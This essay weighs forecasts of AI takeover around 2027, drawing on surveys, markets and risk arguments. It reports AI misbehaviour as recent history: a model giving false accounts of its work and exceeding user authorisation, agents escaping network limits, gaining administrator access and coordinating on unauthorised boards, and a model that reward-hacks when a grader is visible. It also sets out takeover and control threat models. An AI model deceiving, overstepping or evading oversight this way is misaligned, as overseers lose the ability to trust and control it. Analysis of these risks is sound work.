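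OpenAI's newest model had similar problems. In late September, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without asking them.

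Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks and was less likely to give up halfway. Greater ability clearly didn't make the model more obedient. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. This supports Christiano's worry, because customers want persistence and the July agents had far too much of it.

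Still, OpenAI tested the model, found the problem and gave up a launch over it, as a careful company should. The tests may have worked only because Astra was bad at hiding its behaviour, and a model better at hiding it might have passed. But people who raise this objection should say what evidence would change their minds, because no test could reassure anyone if a pass is taken to show that the model is good at deception.

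OpenAI is also keeping the underlying model and trying to improve it. Not selling a model protects customers but does less to reduce the danger Kokotajlo describes, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a misalignment rating of "low". This is some evidence that Astra's problems come from particular training choices, and that another developer can avoid them. However, Anthropic was rating its own product, and METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence for a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6. The low rating also doesn't conflict with Christiano's argument, because he expects a takeover from systems far more capable than Opus 5.5.

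### Does cheating turn into something worse?

A better test of the argument is whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes dangerous in other ways. In 2025, the researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then gave immoral answers on other subjects too, suggesting theft and violence as ways to make money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. If all misbehaviour spread like this, routine cheating would be very alarming.

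Anthropic researchers Qi and colleagues got a different result in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, including many that could only be passed by cheating or were otherwise broken. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how it cheated on dozens of tests, including a simulation of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. But it was no worse than ordinary Opus when a task didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when somebody tried to persuade it.

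The one exception was that Hacker Opus would do these things if the researchers told it they would grade the result and made the grader clearly visible.

This result supports people who doubt that score-chasing leads to a desire for power, because the cheating spread from one graded task to another without changing how the model behaved elsewhere. But it also suggests that a model can have decent values and ignore them whenever it thinks it is being scored. Companies could easily create that situation by accident, for example by giving agents sales targets or ranking them by how much research they finish.

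Neither experiment involved a system that could have taken over anything. Hacker Opus shows that misbehaviour doesn't have to spread, which weakens a step that Christiano's argument depends on. But nobody knows whether misbehaviour would stay contained in a system that plans for months and understands how its own training works.

### Could misalignment slow AI research?

AI systems that cheat would probably also be bad researchers. An agent that invents results wastes the time of anyone who relies on them, and a company can't hand over its research to systems it has to watch constantly. So the misalignment that makes a fast takeoff dangerous might also prevent one.

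Suppose AI does a piece of research in a tenth of the time people need, and checking work takes people as long as doing it. If people check a tenth of the AI's work, the project takes 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the old time, so research is five times as fast. If they have to check half of it, the project takes 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 of the old time, and research is only about 1.7 times as fast.

OpenAI has already delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of AI misbehaviour. It also temporarily stopped some training and testing of its most capable systems after an agent got past its network restrictions.

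But the delay would not affect all research equally. A company can usually tell whether a new training method saves money by using it and comparing costs. It is much harder to tell whether a new safety method has made a model honest or only better at seeming honest. Cheating would therefore be easier to catch in research that makes AI more capable than in safety research. Agent-4 exploits this difference in *AI 2027*.

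Open misbehaviour like Astra's probably does make a 2027 catastrophe less likely, but the argument also assumes that people notice the cheating. If the cheating is well hidden and AI's work looks good enough, managers have no reason to slow down, so there is no delay to make a catastrophe less likely in the cases where the danger is greatest.

### Would there be a warning?

Zack Korman, who runs a company that uses AI to monitor AI agents, worried about human extinction in 2016 but no longer does. He told Shapira on Doom Debates that "bad things can happen without it being extinction", and that people would then get a chance to stop things. He expects AI to cause many security failures and thinks people will learn from each.

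Shapira replied that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button to press. Korman said that another company might warn OpenAI that its agents were out of control, and that Trump could order drone strikes if OpenAI couldn't stop them.

The events of July partly support each of them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so an outside victim helped stop the attack. But the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems over the next few days. They eventually gained administrator access to the system running their test, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

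Korman's argument is strongest if AI systems make many clumsy attempts before a serious one. If they made ten independent attempts to gain power, and people had an even chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because copies of a model share its strengths and weaknesses, and in July any agent that found a useful trick could post it for the others. A system that understood its situation would also have good reason to wait until it was likely to succeed.

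The economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects people to make AI safe the way they made flying safe, by finding the cause of each crash and fixing it. He doubts that a long pause for research would help, because researchers learn about such problems by working with real systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he tries to escape, until he stops trying. They then plan to make ten million copies of Decker and his friends and give the copies superhuman strength. The demons can learn very little from Decker's good behaviour so far about how ten million much stronger humans would behave.

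The story shows why a record of fixed problems might mean little once a system is stronger than its overseers. Its argument is easier to make because the prisoner already wants to be free. Training helps create an AI's aims, whereas the beatings only restrain Decker's, and Hacker Opus ended up wanting good grades and showed no general wish to escape. But a plane crash is also a poor model for AI risk, because a crash never makes the next plane harder to inspect.

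A warning is less useful if AI is improving quickly when it arrives. The first message appeared on the July board on 8 July, and METR published its investigation seven weeks later, on 26 August. If AI research is moving at twice its old pace, seven weeks bring about 14 weeks of ordinary progress, and people can still apply what they have learned to similar systems. At the speed *AI 2027* imagines for September 2027, seven weeks would bring seven years of progress in algorithms, and the company would have replaced the system long before investigators published their findings about it.

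Some people expect a warning too large to ignore. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who advise the US government on AI risk, call this an "AI Chernobyl". In one of their examples, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that Trump and Xi would then negotiate directly, but that neither country yet has the technology to verify that the other has stopped. So even after such an accident, the two countries might not be able to trust each other to keep to a pause.

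All of this is consistent with the claim that the point of no return comes before visible harm, because that claim is about the attempt that succeeds and Korman is talking about the failures that come before it. Several frightening incidents in 2026 and 2027 could be followed by a takeover that nobody notices until it is too late. The warnings would help only if people acted on them before the takeover. People have already had some warnings, though Christiano describes the harm so far as very small-scale. He thinks similar behaviour by much more powerful systems could do irreversible harm.

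### Getting power, and keeping it

In his second lecture, Christiano said AI systems could use hacking, persuasion and political influence, drones and robots, and new kinds of weapons against people. He also explained why people might not simply switch them off. Companies and countries that stopped using AI would fall behind those that kept using it. A great many people would have to agree on a shutdown, and AI systems could interfere with their efforts to agree.

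In the podcast that Mowshowitz discusses, Christiano added that AI companies have poor security. If a developer built a dangerous model and decided not to use it, someone might steal it. The developer would then have a reckless competitor with an equally good system, and pausing would look much less attractive.

Korman thinks intelligence alone wouldn't be enough for an AI to take control, and that humanity could "easily, trivially" defeat a country of Einsteins in a data centre. Humans have the weapons and the power stations, and an AI has neither hands nor a factory. Prakash Narayanan similarly argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre. To build an army of robots, an AI would need mines, factories and years of construction, and people would probably ask what they were for.

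This is a strong reason to doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone within weeks of arriving. It is a weaker reason to doubt that people would lose control quickly, because an AI may not need any factories if it can influence the people who own them. For example, a general with a thousand drones would not stop an AI whose advice he always follows. Agent-5 gains its influence this way in *AI 2027*, before anyone builds the robot factories.

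At the end of 2027, the humans in the story could probably still switch Agent-5 off, so the point of no return has not quite passed under Scott Alexander's strict definition. It probably has passed under Kokotajlo's 2020 definition, because people working to reduce the risk have lost most of their influence. The time an AI needs to acquire physical power could delay Alexander's date by years while hardly affecting Kokotajlo's.

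Christiano's definition of a takeover is close to the strict one, because it requires AI systems to be as hard to stop as an army. For a takeover to happen by late 2027, they would have to gain that much power, or the obedience of people who have it, within about a year. He says much of the risk lies further off. His estimates for the next year have also changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, according to Infobae, and by November he thought the risk was nearer 10% than 1%. He calls all such figures subjective opinions. Korman could also reasonably say that cheating on tests, however frequent, doesn't show how a conflict with humanity would go.

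The two sides picture different conflicts. Korman imagines people discovering a hostile AI and deciding to fight it, in which case people would probably have a large advantage for some years. Christiano imagines AI systems that people depend on and only partly distrust, with no obvious day to start fighting. Christiano's scenario seems more likely if the AI is clever, since it would have good reason to avoid a fight it would lose.

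### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without a fight, by giving up power bit by bit, even if no AI plotted against them. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud discussed the idea in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* (2025).

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, and a company needs staff, who might leave if it treats them badly. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, employers will replace people with it. Each replacement could be sensible for the employer, and any company that refuses may lose to its competitors.

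People would then have less to bargain with, since a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' work. Governments funded by oil often pay less attention to their citizens than governments that depend on taxing them, and a government funded almost entirely by AI companies might do the same. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence the law, while AI-generated media influenced what voters wanted. By the time most people wanted to reverse these changes, they might no longer have the power to do so.

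Good behaviour by AI models offers little protection here, since they might be doing exactly what their owners ask. There might be no warning shot either. If an AI hacks a company, somebody can investigate, but a ministry that replaces another fifth of its staff with AI to save money creates no incident to investigate. Life could become more comfortable for years while people's influence declined, so this is perhaps the clearest case in which the point of no return comes before visible harm.

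The outcome isn't inevitable. People would still have votes and property, and they could pass laws to share the wealth and keep humans in important jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such laws would also depend on institutions that no longer needed people, but voters would have a long time to act before that happened, and they could respond to changes in employment, wages and tax revenue.

It is very hard to fit this process into 2027. If AI took on 5% of people's remaining work each year, people would be doing half as much as today after about 13 years. At 20% a year, which would be extremely fast for a whole economy, it would take about three years, so a process that began in January 2027 would reach the halfway point in early 2030. People would also still have considerable bargaining power if they did half the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow diffusion suggest the process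 would take much longer.

Gradual disempowerment therefore adds to the total risk over the century but adds almost nothing to the risk in the next year or two. Someone who accepts the argument has a reason to worry even if takeoff is slow, AI companies solve misalignment and every attempted takeover fails. Gradual disempowerment could still make a fast takeover easier, since an AI like Agent-5 would gain influence much more easily over a government that had already handed most of its work to machines.

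## What past forecasts, surveys and markets say about near dates

People have been setting dates for human-level AI for at least sixty years. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which was clearly wrong by 1985. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, but Vinge also said he'd be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so he may still be nearly right.

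Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. A date in that range is near enough to sound important, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

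These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident about a date. They are weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because the same predictions would have failed by 2026 whether it was one year away or a hundred.

Some old forecasts look much better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a method that compares the speed of computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it around 2000 and got dates in the late 2020s.

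Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the most influential forecast of its time, may have predicted AGI too late. Her median was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that she was right about most things, including the huge growth in data centres, but that her date was roughly twenty years too late. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and later estimates put the figure at about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about 4 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. The mistake about algorithms is fairly clear, but the twenty-year figure compares her date with what people expect now, so her date could still prove right.

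### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough forecasts since 2025 for others to track how their views have changed. However, they have changed which milestone they emphasise, so consecutive dates often refer to different milestones.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
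| December 2025 to January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates got later during 2025 mostly because the forecasters changed their models. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that better modelling changed their minds more than anything AI did that year. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July after correcting mistakes and seeing METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down. In December the project replaced its model with one that assumed AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, which put full coding automation three to five years later.

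The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026 because of new evidence. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's revised time horizons and results for newer models suggested faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder (AC) would need from three years to one.

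The dates barely moved in August, but the method did. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, no longer relied only on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was about 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would bring it to about 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

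log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and leads to May 2028. If uplift in August was really only 1.2, the same sum gives May 2029.

They also decided in August to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, they hadn't been consistent about whether to allow for a government slowdown, so some of the difference between older and newer dates may come from the change in assumptions rather than a change in their views. Although the median moved slightly earlier, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, and that his most likely year was now 2028.

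Three months later, everyone on the team expected an SAR in 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before and would have moved 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI was multiplying its pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues wrote that even Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of this by November.

They extrapolated from there in several ways. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gave an SAR in mid-2028, while extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it had automated gave late 2027. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In the median simulation, an SAR arrived in February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the dates got later.

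The February date depends heavily on METR's estimate. Keeping only the simulations that fit a surprising number selects the ones where AI takes off unusually quickly. This is sensible if the number is right, but METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, and if that is the true figure, the filter has kept the wrong simulations. A forecaster who sees something he thought had a 4% chance should change his mind a good deal, but he should also wonder more than usual whether the measurement is wrong.

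### Does the date keep slipping?

When Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025, critics said the forecast had failed. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, complained that America had built its AI policy on a work of fiction, and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about it too. The Guardian reported the delay in January 2026. Antena 3 in Romania picked up the story, and its article *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that superintelligence was now due in 2034.

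The project replied that the newspapers had compared the most likely year it gave in 2025 with median dates it gave in 2026. Some had also mistaken Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's. A reader could easily conclude that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2034, whereas his median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The forecasters accepted part of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently.

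Still, the critics had a point, because Kokotajlo's forecast date for AGI moved back about as fast as time passed. In December 2022, his median was 2027, between four and five years away. In January 2026, it was December 2030, still almost five years away.

His longer record is different. His median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2029 in 2021, so for years it moved earlier. Given the AI progress and disappointments since 2018, someone who follows the evidence would have moved their date in both directions, as he has.

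Whether other people can predict the direction of a forecaster's revisions is a better test than whether the forecaster revises at all. If Kokotajlo knew in August that he would probably choose an earlier date in November, he should have chosen it in August. His revisions have come in runs, steadily earlier until 2022, later throughout 2025, and earlier again in 2026. This suggests that he and his colleagues may react too little at first and then have to catch up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes much the same complaint about everyone who changed their mind after METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their progress for months. He is right that past mistakes matter less than what happens next, but they help us decide how wide a range to put around the next date.

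Marcus wrote that AGI was definitely not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's shift to a 2030 forecast couldn't establish that, because by the same reasoning his return to 2027 would establish that AGI was near.

The team's views about danger have changed less than its forecast dates. In the comments on a copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, somebody asked how P(doom) had changed. One of the forecasters answered that governance had gone worse than expected and technical safety research had gone better, and that the two roughly cancelled out.

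### Marking their own work

*AI 2027* was detailed enough for its authors to check it later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July 2026.

The scenario, published in April 2025, reaches the start of 2027 after 21 months and the end of it after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those points would come after 32 and 51 months, so the events of 2027 would run from December 2027 to about July 2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates, because companies can't keep adding computers and staff as quickly as they have.

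The 65% depends on how they averaged. According to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging all fifteen gave 75%. To stop computing power from dominating, they averaged within each category first and got 58–66%. This seems fair, and it lowered their own score.

Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Most of the respectable overall grade came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The AI Futures Project replied that uplift is very hard to measure, and that it had started the scenario with too high a number because METR hadn't yet published its trial of programmers. The project thought uplift had grown a lot during 2025, but from a lower base.

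By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up research so much that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's prediction about this speedup had gone from doing worst to doing best in nine months. AI's contribution to research probably did grow quickly in 2026. But nobody measures it well, as this reversal shows, and the case for 2027 now depends on it more than on anything else.

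Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their predictions for 2025 to be about right, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but often fail in practice. They had predicted that the leading company would be 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, but it was only 0–2 months ahead. In August they added that, as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

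Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has held up well. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that somebody who didn't check the date might take it for a slightly garbled history of the past four years. His judgment is informal, and he helped write *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had less reason to be kind, were also impressed by the essay's predictions about technology, though not by those about society. But its predictions mostly required extending ordinary trends, so their success shows little about whether Kokotajlo can forecast an intelligence explosion.

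### Who has been too slow

Unlike Simon, most forecasters have lately underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

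In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Well-known predictions by famous people have done badly, however. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five such predictions by August, and only the one about a mathematics medal had come true. Hinton's warning that radiologists would soon be obsolete had failed, and so had Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate shows little about careful forecasters. It also makes no allowance for near misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic missed his 2025 date for AI to write 90%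 of code, but by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code.

Todd's finding doesn't hold for every set of questions, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasters who overshot, though its author didn't think they should change their views much. It also notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. These two expectations don't have to go together, since someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think high scores mean little for real work.

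People have underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is some evidence that they also expect an SAR too late. But they could be wrong about benchmarks and still be right about an SAR, and Naam would say that they are now.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys mostly give later dates than Kokotajlo's, and their questions are about harder milestones. In the largest, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation rather than every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

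These answers can't both be right, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The 69-year gap shows that most of the researchers hadn't thought about the question long enough to have a stable view. They also change their minds; a year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060.

Answers to the 2023 survey implied a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, which is a more extreme event than an SAR. The survey is usually quoted as evidence for long timelines.

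*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is also demanding. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it does happen, an even chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

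Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus and improve a public score. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The middle dates below come from the site's question list in late July.

| Who | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
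| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system chats like a human, passes language and maths tests and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
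| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General AI": one system passes a harder conversation test, answers exam questions, programs, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

All these dates predate METR's November report, so they don't show how the same people would answer now. Metaculus users could have changed their forecasts within hours of the report. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

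The different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. An SAR could arrive years before a robot assembles a model car or AI beats the best tenth of lawyers. But if an SAR arrived in 2027 and takeoff was as fast as Kokotajlo expects, AI would meet the institute's definition soon afterwards. Most of a panel whose middle date is 2050 must therefore doubt the early SAR, the fast takeoff or both.

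### Agreement over a thousand years

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger from AI. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They brought together 22 people, some of them AI experts who were very worried and the rest sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them at length and looked for questions that would settle their disagreement.

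The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group's estimate moved much towards the other's during the project.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow once AI was better than people at nearly all economically important work. Both thought such AI would probably exist by 2100, and the sceptics had heard the arguments for concern, so neither doubt about AI progress nor unfamiliarity with the arguments explains the disagreement well. The sceptics started from how rarely species as numerous and adaptable as ours die out, and wanted very strong evidence before abandoning that starting point. The worried group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous by default, and that the people who called it safe should have to prove it.

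Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Neither side expected the next few years to settle much of the disagreement. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of twenty.

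They then asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being. The worried group gave AI a 40% chance of causing one of these, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about how soon harm would come and what form it would take. The sceptics thought serious harm from AI was quite likely, but expected it to take centuries.

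The two questions differ in more than the deadline, so the extra time can't explain all of the agreement. Only extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers counted as a catastrophe by 2100. If AI took control and left billions of people alive and comfortable, the answer would have been "no". The study also had few participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. It is good evidence of why the two camps differ, but it does little to show which is right.

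### Interest rates and bets

Investors might be better judges than survey respondents, because they lose money when they are wrong. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that both good and bad AI should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now. If they expect to be dead, they have less reason still. Lenders would then demand a higher rate. In a simple form,

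r = ρ + δ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the expected growth of income and σ is how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1%, no chance of extinction, growth of 2% and σ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 20%, the rate becomes 21%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it becomes 13%.

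Long-term real rates in 2023 were far below such levels, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. An investor who correctly expected it sooner could profit by betting that rates would rise, as long as other investors started worrying before the catastrophe.

The same reasoning applies to a near date. Suppose investors thought there was a 20% chance that everyone would be dead by the end of 2030, about when this happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Someone lending for the four years until then would want about 5.7 percentage points more interest each year, because 1.057^4 × 0.8 is about 1.

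But interest rates reflect what investors believe, and they may never have thought about an AI catastrophe. A few worried people with modest savings can't move the market for government bonds. Even a fund manager who agreed with Kokotajlo might not bet on higher rates, since he could lose his clients long before rates rose. Rates are also a poor measure of whether investors expect a loss of control in which people survive and the economy booms. They would probably rise because of the growth, whether or not investors expected humans to stay in charge.

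Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. Bryan Caplan, a sceptical economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky got round this in 2017 by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

This works, but it is nearly the same as a loan. Doubling $100 over 13 years is a real interest rate of about 5.5%, and people who aren't worried about AI often borrow on worse terms. So the bet doesn't show how likely Yudkowsky thinks extinction is. Caplan also has to trust him to pay, and someone who expects the world to end may not save the money. Bets on milestones such as an SAR avoid the problem of collecting after an extinction date, if the two sides can agree on who decides whether one has arrived.

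### What 2027 will show

By the end of 2027 we should know much more about whose forecasts to trust. Suppose one view gives a 60% chance of an SAR by then and another gives 10%, and that somebody trusts both equally. If no SAR arrives, the first view had given this a 40% chance and the second a 90% chance. Trust in the first view should become

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

and trust in the second about 0.69. If an SAR does arrive, the same calculation with 0.6 and 0.1 gives 0.86 and 0.14.

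| What happens | Trust in the 60% view | Trust in the 10% view |
|---|---|---|
| An SAR arrives by the end of 2027 | 86% | 14% |
| No SAR by the end of June, with no slowdown | 42% | 58% |
| No SAR by the end of 2027, with no slowdown | 31% | 69% |
| A slowdown from January makes an SAR impossible that year | 50% | 50% |

The arrival of an SAR would change more minds than its failure to arrive, because the first view already allowed a 40% chance of failure. People who hold that view could fairly say in 2028 that they had been unlucky, but they could not fairly say so every year. The June figures assume that an SAR is equally likely to arrive in any month.

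A deliberate slowdown would make the test less informative, because both views concern what happens if nobody slows down. If companies stopped in January, both views would predict no SAR, so its absence wouldn't favor either. Someone who didn't account for the slowdown would wrongly shift to 31% and 69%. If the slowdown began in October, the nine months before it would still count, and the probabilities would shift to about 37% and 63%.

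A slowdown could even be weak evidence for the first view. Governments and companies are more likely to stop if their newest systems frighten them, which is more likely if an SAR was close. The evidence would be weak because they might also stop after an accident with a much less capable system.

One of the more public tests should come earlier, because Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to be clearly false by the middle of the year, but notes that Anthropic's statements leave it unclear how confident the company is. It adds that the answer could take longer if companies keep the most powerful systems internal. Similarly, if a company built an SAR in November 2027 and used it only for its own research, people outside could spend the first months of 2028 shifting their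 trust in the wrong direction.

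## What the date changes in policy and personal decisions

Governments and companies have to make decisions before anyone knows whether the 2027 forecasts are right. Mowshowitz suggests in thezvi testing every plan against both possibilities. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

Many long-run proposals have trouble with the first half of this test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its authors don't expect governments to adopt it right away, so they also describe stages that would lead up to it. That approach is sensible if a government has twenty years, but in twelve months it might not get past the first stage.

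If companies paused for six months in 2027 as an emergency measure but made little progress on safety, they would restart with the same problems and perhaps less public support for another pause.

### Is it too early to pause?

Christiano wants AI companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano and Wiblin say that slowing down now would give people time to build the security and governance they need to slow down more sharply later. Christiano's advice therefore applies whether or not the worst danger arrives in 2027, because it depends on companies being unable to stop safely now. For instance, somebody might steal a dangerous model and keep working on it.

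The AI Futures Project's forecasters think it is extremely urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That order makes sense when time is so short, because a few companies could stop within weeks if they all agreed, while a treaty would probably take much longer.

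Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. Patel introduces his discussion with Kokotajlo with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The worry is reasonable because a pause needs public support. If nothing alarming happened during the pause, people might decide that the danger had been exaggerated and refuse a second pause.

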